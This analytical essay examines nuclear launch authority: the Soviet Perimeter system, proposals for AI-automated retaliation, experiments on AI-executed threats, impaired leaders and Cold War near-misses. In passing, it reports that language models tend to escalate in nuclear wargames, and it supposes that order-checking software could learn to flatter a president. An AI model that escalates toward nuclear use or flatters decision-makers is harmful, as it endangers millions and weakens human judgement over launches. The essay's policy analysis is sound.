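The crew's freedom to refuse is the least certain part. They would be underground and out of touch with their superiors, and would know little more than what the system reported. They might see no reason to kill millions of people after their own country was destroyed, or they might see doing so as their job. No published document describes their orders in enough detail to tell. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, was uneasy that the system gave so few people control over launch orders and relied so heavily on automation.

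Perimeter could also have made war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less need to launch on an uncertain warning. Moscow kept the system secret, and it couldn't deter Washington until Washington knew about it, so its more useful effect was probably to reassure Soviet leaders. Only Russian records could show how long Perimeter operated. The Archive thinks it may have been in operation as late as the early 1990s, while Schwartz and Horowitz allow that some form of it may still be active.

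### Proposals for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in a 2019 *War on the Rocks* article that the United States needs a similar system based on AI. New weapons such as hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time between the first warning and the first explosion. An enemy might therefore expect to destroy American command and control before the President could respond. The proposed system would detect an attack and carry out responses the President had chosen in advance, so the enemy could not hope to escape retaliation by striking quickly.

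Lowther and McGiffin are right that a short attack could leave a president almost no time. But the United States could still retaliate with submarines at sea or through airborne command posts. Russia relies more on land-based missiles. Speakers in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argue that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

Schwartz and Horowitz collect objections to automated launch in general, including false alarms, the difficulty of training and inspecting machine-learning systems, and hacking by a hostile state or group that might want to start a war or prevent retaliation. Automated systems can also fail faster than people can react, and no one could reverse a nuclear launch. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market recovered.

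It is easy to underestimate how reliable an automatic retaliation system must be. Suppose that the chance of an attack designed to destroy the American leadership is one in 10,000 a year, and that an automatic system would halve it. If an accidental launch is as bad as an attack, the system reduces the overall danger only if it launches by mistake less than once in 20,000 years. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 60,000 years of operation without an error to show this with 95% confidence. The attack probability is invented, but any plausible figure would require a test too long to run. Waiting for explosions, as Perimeter does, makes a mistaken launch less likely than relying on warning sensors would, but it gives up some of the speed that Lowther and McGiffin want.

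Automation may nevertheless appeal to people under pressure. In war games run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, some players who feared losing control of their forces gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites. Others, surprisingly often, wanted an algorithm to decide. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* notes that the games were short and the players rarely explained how the automation would work, so their choices may reflect their fear more than what a government would build.

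The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* finds a growing international consensus that machines must not replace human judgement in a launch, but no agreed definitions or rules. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control, but that Russia has not. Perimeter would satisfy a loose version of such a commitment, since its bunker crew keeps humans in the loop.

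### Threats that a computer carries out

Lowther and McGiffin want automation for defence, while Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use it for blackmail. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying one out would invite destruction. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because the other driver then knows that only he can avoid the crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer could have the same effect, because a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal", as the political scientist Dan Reiter writes in a passage Schwartz and Horowitz quote.

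Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that President Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's intervention. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders.

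| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person saw one version | Each person saw one version, in milder wording | Each member saw both versions, in random order and the milder wording |
| Expected chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
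| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed intervention, against 10.9% without automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About nine points lower |
| Expected chance of a nuclear accident | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The public results on credibility are fairly strong, since they held up when Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. That sentence had made the first experiment a favourable test. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, calls it "an easier test", while the published article calls it fair. Even in that experiment, 42% to 47% of participants supported intervention despite the threat.

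Members of Parliament were less willing to defy the automated threat but did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out, which contradicts the theory that automation works by making threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members were less certain of their estimate for the automated system and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that they found backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. The difference in willingness may also be due to chance. A difference that large would occur by chance alone about 2% of the time, and a standard correction for testing three outcomes would raise that to about 6%, above the usual 5% limit.

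Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a wider audience, that automated threats "were more credible" and made respondents more willing to back down. That fits the first public sample but leaves out the mixed results from the other two. They oppose building such systems and present their findings as a warning that other states may be tempted to build them. They think the temptation would be greatest for a country that fears losing its leadership to a first strike or is losing a conventional war, which is also when its leaders would be hardest to deter.

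Participants in the experiments read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system's existence. In a real crisis, Moscow would have to convince NATO that the computer was switched on and that nobody could stop it. A government would have good reason to keep a secret override and deny having one, so its opponents could reasonably suspect that one existed. If they guessed wrong and intervened, only the people the system was built to exclude might still prevent a launch.

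## Leaders impaired by illness, drink or distress

A drunk or confused president is harder to stop than a suicidal missile officer, because he needs nobody's consent to order a nuclear strike. This sole authority rests more on policy than on any statute. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to a 1948 National Security Council paper that left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the President "when he considers such decision to be required". The study cites a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president having sole authority.

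### What American officers could refuse

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the President after a warning from cases in which the President wakes the military. In the second case, no warheads are on their way and officers have time to ask why the President is calling. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked his operations centre what was going on, and then asked the President.

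Officers must refuse an illegal order. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be necessary, must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not harm civilians out of proportion to the military aim. An officer who wrongly refuses a lawful order risks up to five years' confinement in peacetime and possibly death in wartime.

Commanders have stopped short of promising to refuse an order outright. In November 2017 General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, said he would tell a president if an order was illegal, and he expected the president to then ask what would be legal. The Congressional Research Service also thinks legal doubts are more likely to change an order than to stop it. Kehler told the Senate in the same month that, faced with such doubts, he would have said he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know.

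The law is also a weak check on a president in war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians but saved 170 million Americans would be proportionate if the planners could show it would work. He is not very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he sees little protection against one who is erratic during a war.

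Missile crews are even less likely to stop an order, because they presume it is legal. Five crews control each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and two of them are enough to launch. Even if each crew had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the squadron would still launch 81% of the time.

Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to serve on a missile crew in 1973, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The evidence for this is good, because a board heard his case and newspapers covered it in 1975. The Air Force maintained that he had no need to know, and in practice a crew has no way to check whether the president is sane.

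### Nixon's drinking and Schlesinger's instruction

The best evidence that Richard Nixon drank during a crisis is a transcript from 11 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war. The British prime minister wanted to telephone Nixon, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told an aide that Nixon had been "loaded" when he and Kissinger last spoke. The transcript does not show that Nixon gave any dangerous order.

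The following month, according to *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), Nixon told a group of congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. The account appears to rest on the recollection of people who were there. The remark is also poor evidence of impairment, because it was a fair description of his power.

In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon. Knight-Boyle's source is a newspaper obituary of Schlesinger. Within weeks of Nixon's resignation, newspapers had published a similar story from unnamed Pentagon officials, which Schlesinger is said to have confirmed later. No written instruction has surfaced, so the evidence is at best a participant's recollection.

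The instruction might not have worked, because commanders had no duty to follow it and Schlesinger might never have heard about an order. Lewis and Tertrais found that officials disagree about the defence secretary's place in the chain of command. One official told the Senate in 2017 that orders run through the secretary, while William Perry, a former defence secretary, says that orders can bypass the secretary and that the secretary cannot stop them.

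The evidence for a story about April 1969 is weaker still. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 people, Nixon supposedly got drunk and ordered a nuclear strike, and Kissinger supposedly persuaded the Joint Chiefs to wait until he was sober. The source is hearsay, a remark attributed to a CIA official and published three decades later. An American pilot has since recalled waiting in South Korea at about that time with orders to prepare for a nuclear attack on a North Korean airfield. Declassified plans from later that year also include nuclear options against North Korea. The pilot's account and the plans make an alert plausible, but they are not evidence that Nixon was drunk or ordered a strike.

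### Pretending to be mad

In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, and B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols near Alaska. Declassified records show that he wanted to alarm Soviet leaders into pressing North Vietnam to settle. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his memoirs that Nixon called the idea behind such threats the "madman theory". The Soviets made no known concession in response.

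The records are good evidence that the alert was calculated, because officials planned it in advance, gave it a purpose and limited what the forces could do. But Soviet officers could not read those records, and most of the Americans who carried out the alert did not know its purpose. A leader who cultivates a reputation for irrationality makes real impairment harder to recognise. His advisers might pass on a dangerous order because they take it for another bluff, and an enemy who believes the act might strike first.

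### General Milley in January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask about President Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. In a memorandum for Congress, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) wrote that he told her the President is the sole authority but "doesn't launch them alone". He then met senior officers, including one from the Pentagon's command centre, "to refresh on these procedures".

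Knight-Boyle writes that Milley told officers to call him if the President gave a nuclear order. Milley denied trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the normal procedure already includes him. Milley's memorandum lists the chairman, the defence secretary and legal counsel among the main participants in a decision conference, where participants authenticate an order and discuss its legality and proportionality. None of them can veto the order. Milley was enforcing the rules if he only reminded officers to hold the conference, but not if he told them to wait for his approval, as Schlesinger reportedly did.

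His calls to his Chinese counterpart are easier to assess. Knight-Boyle presents them as a reaction to Trump's behaviour, particularly after the Capitol attack. In his written testimony, *Statement of General Mark A. Milley* (2021), Milley said that he made them because intelligence suggested China feared an American attack, and that the defence secretary's office knew about them. China had asked for the January call on 31 December, before the Capitol attack. Milley had an interest in defending himself, but he named the officials he had informed and offered Congress the phone logs.

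The evidence that Trump was impaired is much weaker. The Salina Post (2021) reported a book's claim that Milley agreed with Pelosi that Trump was in mental decline. It also reported that Milley told Congress he was not qualified to judge Trump's mental health. Milley's assurance to Pelosi that there was "no chance" of an illegal launch was too strong. Kehler thinks such a launch is implausible but possible in theory.

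### Illness and medication in other leaders

| Leader | What happened | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Eden, Britain, 1956 | Took sedatives and a stimulant in the year he ordered the invasion of Suez | Document: his physician's report |
| John F. Kennedy, United States, 1961–63 | Took strong painkillers, steroids and other drugs | Document: medical records |
| Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet Union, 1970s | Became dependent on sedatives as his health failed | Memoir by his doctor |
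| Yuri Andropov, Soviet Union, 1983–84 | Had kidney failure and governed partly from hospital | Document: the medical bulletin issued after his death |
| Ronald Reagan, United States, 1981–89 | May have had early Alzheimer's disease in office; doctors diagnosed it five years after he left | Contested: a son's memoir suggests early signs, but his White House doctors said they saw none |
| François Mitterrand, France, 1981–95 | Hid his cancer for years and was allegedly unfit to govern in his last months in office | Memoir by his doctor |

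Leaders' illnesses are often well documented, but the evidence that they changed decisions is poor. A historian who studied Kennedy's medical records found no sign that the drugs he was taking impaired him during the Cuban missile crisis. Andropov was already very ill when Soviet satellites raised the false alarm that Petrov rejected, but the warning apparently never reached the Soviet leader.

Governments handle planned incapacity better than sudden emergencies. American presidents handed over power for a few hours during medical procedures in 1985, 2002 and 2007, as Lewis and Tertrais note. President Biden did the same in 2021. Boris Yeltsin transferred his powers, including control of nuclear weapons, to his prime minister for about a day during heart surgery in 1996. But when a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, Reagan did not transfer his powers while surgeons operated on him. Hospital staff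 threw away his clothes with his authentication card in them, and the FBI later recovered the card from the rubbish.

Slow decline and drinking are even harder to deal with, because someone has to tell the leader that he is unfit. The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the Vice-President and a majority of the cabinet suspend a president's powers. They have never done so, and they could hardly do it in the minutes between a warning and a launch.

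### Who else takes part in other countries

Lewis and Tertrais compared the nuclear states' arrangements as they stood in 2019. Much of this information comes from former officials and journalists, and some of it may be out of date. Pakistan, for example, has since reorganised its senior military command.

| Country | Who decides | Who else has a part | If the leader is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
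| Russia | President | The defence minister and the chief of the general staff help prepare the authorisation; outsiders do not know whether either could block it | Prime minister |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Two officials, one military and one civilian, authenticate the order | Up to three deputies, whom the prime minister names in secret |
| France | President | The head of his military staff reportedly enters a separate code | President of the Senate |
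| India | Prime minister, who chairs a political council | The national security adviser probably authenticates the order | Alternative chain of command, details secret |
| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and military chiefs, by consensus or, failing that, by majority | The committee members themselves | Foreign minister, then other civilians |

In Britain, France and India, the second person seems to check who gave the order rather than whether it is wise. A historian claimed that Britain's chief of defence staff must add his own codes, but former officials strongly dispute this. An official without a veto could still stall, and an aide who sees the prime minister in person may notice that he is drunk. Pakistan's committee appears to offer the strongest formal protection against a single impaired leader, though Lewis and Tertrais think the military would probably dominate it.

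### A second authoriser or a vote in Congress

American reformers mostly want to prevent an unwise first strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* One bill would require Congress to approve any first use of nuclear weapons. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, but the first version dates from September 2016, before Trump's election, according to the Congressional Research Service. Another bill would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that, except under enemy attack, the defence secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal.

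The main objection to a second authoriser is that requiring one could leave the country unable to retaliate. Knight-Boyle points out that the official might be dead, out of reach or in disagreement with the President. She also doubts that giving an unelected official a veto is constitutional, and that a presidential appointee would stand up to the President. Some reformers would use the Vice-President and the Speaker of the House instead. Both are elected, and the Speaker may come from the other party.

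Naming substitutes makes it more likely that someone can consent to retaliation, but also that someone will approve a reckless order. Suppose that any official has a 10% chance of being unreachable and, if reached, a 10% chance of approving a reckless order. If only one official can give consent, retaliation fails 10% of the time. If any one of three can, and they are unreachable independently of each other, it fails only 0.1% of the time, though an attack on Washington could kill all three at once. But a president who can reach all three has a 27% chance of finding one who will approve a reckless order.

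The objection about retaliation is strong against a rule that covers every launch, but much weaker against one that covers only first strikes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), a paper by an American advocacy group, argues that most scenarios leave time for several people to decide. A first-strike rule could still make an American threat to use nuclear weapons in defence of an ally less believable, and officials would have to agree on when an enemy attack has begun. Under Betts and Waxman's exception, a false warning could remove the second check just when an anxious president most needed it.

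Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system and that only eliminating nuclear weapons would remove its risks. That conclusion may be premature. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* notes that there has been little systematic comparison of the proposed alternatives, so nobody has shown that they are all worse than sole authority.

### An AI check on the order

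An AI component could check the facts behind an order. If the President ordered retaliation, ordinary software could show everyone in the conference whether any satellite or radar had detected an attack. Machine learning might help more in a slow crisis, when the stated reason for the order is an intelligence report that an enemy is about to strike, because it could search for contrary evidence faster than the staff could.

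Legality is harder to check. Software could quickly check whether lawyers had reviewed the chosen option and whether the targets had changed since, and estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. STRATCOM's lawyers already have a faster review for plans improvised in a crisis, and AI might shorten it further. But lawyers review a prepared option long before the crisis in which a president might use it. In Weaver's example, the strike is lawful only if it would save 170 million people, which depends on what the enemy would otherwise do. No database contains that information, and an impaired president could insist on assuming the worst.

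Software could also detect slurred speech or confused answers, but engineers have no recordings of presidents ordering nuclear strikes to train it on. A president who has just heard that warheads are coming will probably sound distressed even if he is fit to decide, so the software would be most likely to make errors in a real attack.

These uses are speculative, but giving any such software the power to block an order would create a new point of failure. A fault or tampering could prevent retaliation, and an enemy might attack the software instead of the missiles. Engineers could add an override, but an impaired president would use it if he controlled it. If someone else controlled it, that person would be a second authoriser, with the same problems of absence and disagreement. Engineers could also limit the block to times when no attack was under way, but a false warning would then lift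 it.

Software that only displays a warning is safer, because officers can ignore it if it breaks. It could also give a commander like Kehler firmer grounds to question an order. But if the software approved the order, perhaps because it had learned to flatter the President, officers might feel less need to question it.

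## How people behave in nuclear crises

A leader who is sober, healthy and wants to survive can still take a step towards nuclear war by mistake. In a crisis, tired people have to guess an enemy's intentions from incomplete evidence. Historians and psychologists have described several ways these guesses go wrong, all of which happened during the Cold War.

### How misjudgement leads to escalation

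Leaders misread each other's intentions. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, believing that President Kennedy would tolerate them because Moscow had objected little to American missiles in Turkey and Italy. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* calls this a complete misjudgement. American analysts had not expected the missiles, and they estimated that Cuba held at most 10,000 Soviet troops when it held about four times as many. They also did not know that nuclear warheads for use against an invasion had already arrived, so Kennedy could have ordered an invasion without knowing that it might meet a nuclear response.

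People also fit new facts to what they already expect. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace with 269 people aboard. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, quotes the KGB's head of foreign intelligence as saying soon after the shootdown that the authorities had been "absolutely convinced" it was a spy plane. The KGB was also developing a project, RYaN, to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Its proposed warning signs included full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock, most of which usually have innocent explanations. KGB stations abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, so an official in Moscow who expected an attack could easily have found evidence for one.

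Stress and lack of sleep make all this worse. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote that during the Cuban crisis he saw fatigue numb the good sense of normally articulate men. This is one participant's impression, but it is a firsthand account.

In groups, people tend to keep their doubts to themselves. Before the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961, the White House adviser Arthur Schlesinger opposed the plan in memos but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. The psychologist Irving Janis used the episode to illustrate what he called groupthink. Khrushchev's colleagues were no bolder a year later, when only Anastas Mikoyan strongly urged caution about sending missiles to Cuba.

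People often take risks to avoid a loss. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published an experiment that asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200 pounds, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba fits this pattern, because he was falling behind in the arms race and feared that the United States would invade the island. But he may have underestimated the risk, and choices about imaginary money are weak evidence of how heads of government behave.

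Finally, a leader who thinks war is coming may want to strike first. Suppose a country would suffer a loss of 100 if its enemy struck first and a smaller loss, L, if it struck first itself. If neither strikes, there is no war. Let p be the chance that the enemy is about to attack.

**Striking first reduces the expected loss if p > L ÷ 100**

If striking first hardly helps and L is 95, leaders must be more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. If striking first would destroy much of the enemy's arsenal and L is 40, they need only be more than 40% sure. Each side knows the other can make this calculation, which gives both another reason to expect an attack. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, which appears to reprint a Washington Post article, says Soviet doctrine had called for striking first to pre-empt a NATO attack.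 The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had long assumed that such an attack could begin under cover of an exercise.

### Submarine B-59, 27 October 1962

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. By 27 October an American carrier group had surrounded one of them, B-59, and was dropping practice depth charges as a signal to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarine commanders later said they never received the notice, but Peace News reports that B-59 had received it two days earlier. Even a crew that knew about the signal would have had trouble telling practice charges from real ones.

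The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had some reason to think that war had begun. He could not reach Moscow, and most of his news came from intercepted American radio broadcasts. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was also aboard. In his 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he describes compartments at 50°C or more, carbon dioxide at several times the normal level, a lack of drinking water and sailors who fainted. The captains reportedly had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, so it mattered a great deal whether Savitsky believed he was under attack.

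Several people have described what he did next:

| Witness | What Savitsky ordered | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, head of the radio intercept group on B-59 | While submerged, he ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. | He controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. |
| Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59 | He gave that order while submerged and again on the surface, after an American aircraft had fired near the submarine and dropped flares. | The second time, a signals officer got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw the Americans signal an apology and called off the order. |
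| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | On the surface, he called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. | The signals officer was in the way, and Arkhipov called Savitsky back and calmed him down. |
| Arkhipov | None. The aircraft's searchlights had blinded him, though he could have ordered a dive by instinct. | He could soon see that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. |

The accounts are partly compatible, because Savitsky may have called for the torpedo twice. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* covers only the underwater episode, and Ketov's account covers only the surface one. Viktor Mikhailov, the B-59's navigator, also recalled an order for the torpedo, so Savitsky probably did give one at some point. However, the witnesses are less independent than they seem, because Ketov was not aboard, and the accounts by Leonenko and Mikhailov became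 public after Orlov's was already famous.

The evidence for what Arkhipov did is weaker. According to the National Security Archive, none of the other four witnesses saw the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but he never mentioned his own part. His talk was meant to give the public an official version, and he thought the newspaper story about the torpedo was part of a plot to discredit the Soviet armed forces. A draft report that he probably wrote in December 1962 does not mention the incident.

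Witnesses and historians also disagree about how far the order got. The Archive says it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Arms Control Wonk, drawing on Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, says Leonenko passed the order on and the crew later had to close the torpedo doors. The popular story that Arkhipov cast the deciding vote among three officers is even less certain, because Plokhy's book does not confirm that they voted.

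If Leonenko and Ketov are right, Arkhipov was a useful second check because he had different evidence. Savitsky had gone below believing he was under attack, while Arkhipov could still see the American signal lamp. A second officer beside Savitsky, equally hot and tired, might well have agreed with him.

Alexander Mozgovoi, the Russian journalist who published Orlov's account, told the Southeast Missourian (*Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*) that Savitsky was the only one of the four commanders to consider using a weapon without authority. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, suggests that bad communications and failing equipment might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

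### How close Able Archer 83 came to war

NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in Able Archer 83, a command exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983. In the scenario, a Soviet invasion of West Germany led first to limited nuclear strikes and then to an all-out attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for a real first strike.

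The strongest evidence of danger in the 1983 war scare concerns Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs that they were on alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. He later learned that every unit of the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on high alert. *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reports that the Soviets had fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany. *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (National Security Archive, 2021) reports that the CIA acknowledged there could have been "serious escalatory consequences".

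Miles thinks the near-war is a myth. He searched archives across the former Warsaw Pact and found no sign that its leaders had considered a pre-emptive strike. His main arguments are:

- The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down but none about Able Archer. Its first regular meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic matters.
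- Project RYaN could not have raised the alarm, because it was still a research project. Its designers did not settle the list of 292 warning signs until 1986, and many intelligence officers distrusted the computers that were supposed to weigh them.
- East Germany had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no preparations for war. A Soviet officer said his side also monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed it would recognise a real order to release weapons.
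- The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear use. Leaders who feared a hidden attack would have kept it going.

Miles also argues that much of the case that war was close comes from Gordievsky, so the many books that repeat it are not independent sources. He published this article before the State Department released Perroots's memorandum in 2021. In War on the Rocks that year, he replied that the relevant passage describes aircraft fitted with a jamming pod for self-protection and does not prove that they carried nuclear bombs.

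Miles is probably right about the leadership, though his evidence has gaps. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and retired officials had reason to deny that they had panicked. The evidence that some air units went on alert is much better, and Miles accepts that some Soviet forces raised their readiness. These units could have prepared for war while the Politburo paid no attention. The National Security Archive reports that the State Department republished its documentary volume without the Able Archer papers after a court ruling in 2024, which makes the public record harder to check.

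The greater danger may have been the American response. If Perroots had recommended higher readiness, Soviet officers would have seen real NATO preparations during an exercise they already distrusted. He wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known then what he found out later. Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board saying that the officers involved acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Partial ignorance may therefore have helped keep things calm. Software that gave a commander a fuller picture of the Soviet alert within minutes would not necessarily have made him more cautious.

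### What people choose in experiments and wargames

Researchers can't experiment on real crises, so they ask people about hypothetical ones. In 2010 Sagan and two other political scientists, Daryl Press and Benjamin Valentino, asked a sample of Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. Participants chose between conventional and nuclear weapons, which would kill about the same number of Syrians. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance was 45%. The public's aversion to nuclear weapons therefore seemed to depend heavily on how useful the weapons were.

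Sagan and Valentino tested a harder choice in 2015. In their scenario, an Iranian attack on an American aircraft carrier had killed 2,403 people, the same number as at Pearl Harbor, and the American invasion that followed had stalled. The President could continue a ground war expected to kill another 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad.

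| Option offered instead of the ground war | Iranian civilians expected to die | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear strike | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67% |

A twentyfold increase in civilian deaths reduced support for the nuclear strike by only about eight percentage points. The result for conventional bombing suggests that some people objected to nuclear weapons in particular, even when the number of deaths was the same.

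In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 political-military games that American officials and strategic experts played between 1958 and 1972. He found that the players were generally unwilling to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. They worried about uncontrolled escalation and damage to their country's reputation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models, by contrast, tend to escalate in similar games.

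Experience alone may not explain the difference between officials and the public. Survey participants had a few minutes to choose between two options with stated odds, and neither scenario had an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Wargame players could discuss other options, had to deal with a team that reacted, and belonged to an earlier generation. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to give officials and ordinary citizens the same scenario in the same format.

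Nobody dies in a war game, and looking prudent may help a player's career. The studies are therefore better evidence of what makes people more or less willing to use nuclear weapons than of how often a frightened president would use them.

### Judgement or luck

One reading of the Cold War is that human judgement prevented a nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev feared one and looked for a compromise. Perroots waited for more information, Arkhipov apparently calmed his captain, and Stanislav Petrov rejected a satellite's warning.

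Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth found some statistical support for this reading in a 1987 study of 19 crises that American presidents faced after the Second World War. They used historical accounts to count how many of seven faults appeared in the government's decision-making in each crisis, such as ignoring alternatives or failing to examine the risks of the favoured plan or to prepare for what might go wrong. Separate experts rated the outcomes. The number of faults had a correlation of 0.64 with worse outcomes for American interests and 0.62 with greater international conflict, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

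These correlations are high but imprecise. With only 19 crises, the 95% confidence interval for the second runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Historians also know how each crisis ended, so they may describe the discussions before a disaster more harshly. The political scientist David Welch disputed the study's high marks for Kennedy's handling of the Cuban crisis. Difficult crises may also cause both hurried decisions and bad outcomes.

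The other reading is that people created the danger and survived partly by luck. Khrushchev sent the missiles, and American officers harassed submarines without knowing what they carried. In *The world's narrow escape from nuclear war*, Plokhy credits the searchlight stuck in B-59's hatch with giving Arkhipov time to see the American apology. He borrows the phrase "plain dumb luck" from former secretary of state Dean Acheson.

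Both readings can be true of the same night. The stuck searchlight would not have helped if Arkhipov had misread the signal or Savitsky had ignored him, and without it Arkhipov might have been too late. Human judgement may have been the best protection available once the danger existed, but that doesn't mean people make the world safer overall than a system that gave them fewer chances to create it.

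### Learning from crises that ended well

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the Cold War passed without a great-power war because continuously high risk was managed, sometimes only barely. As with unauthorised launches, we cannot tell from the clean record alone whether they are right. If there were 20 serious nuclear crises, then under the rule of three the risk of nuclear use could be as high as about 15% per crisis.

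Survivorship weakens the evidence further. Historians can study the record only if somebody survived to do so. Suppose that each crisis has a chance p of causing a nuclear war, that there are n crises, and that a war leaves people able to study the record with probability s. Let C be the chance of having no war at all, (1 − p) to the power n. Then:

**Chance that surviving historians see a clean record = C ÷ (C + s × (1 − C))**

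| Chance that historians survive a war (s) | Clean record after 20 crises at 1% risk each | Clean record after 20 crises at 10% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 12% |
| 10% | 98% | 58% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

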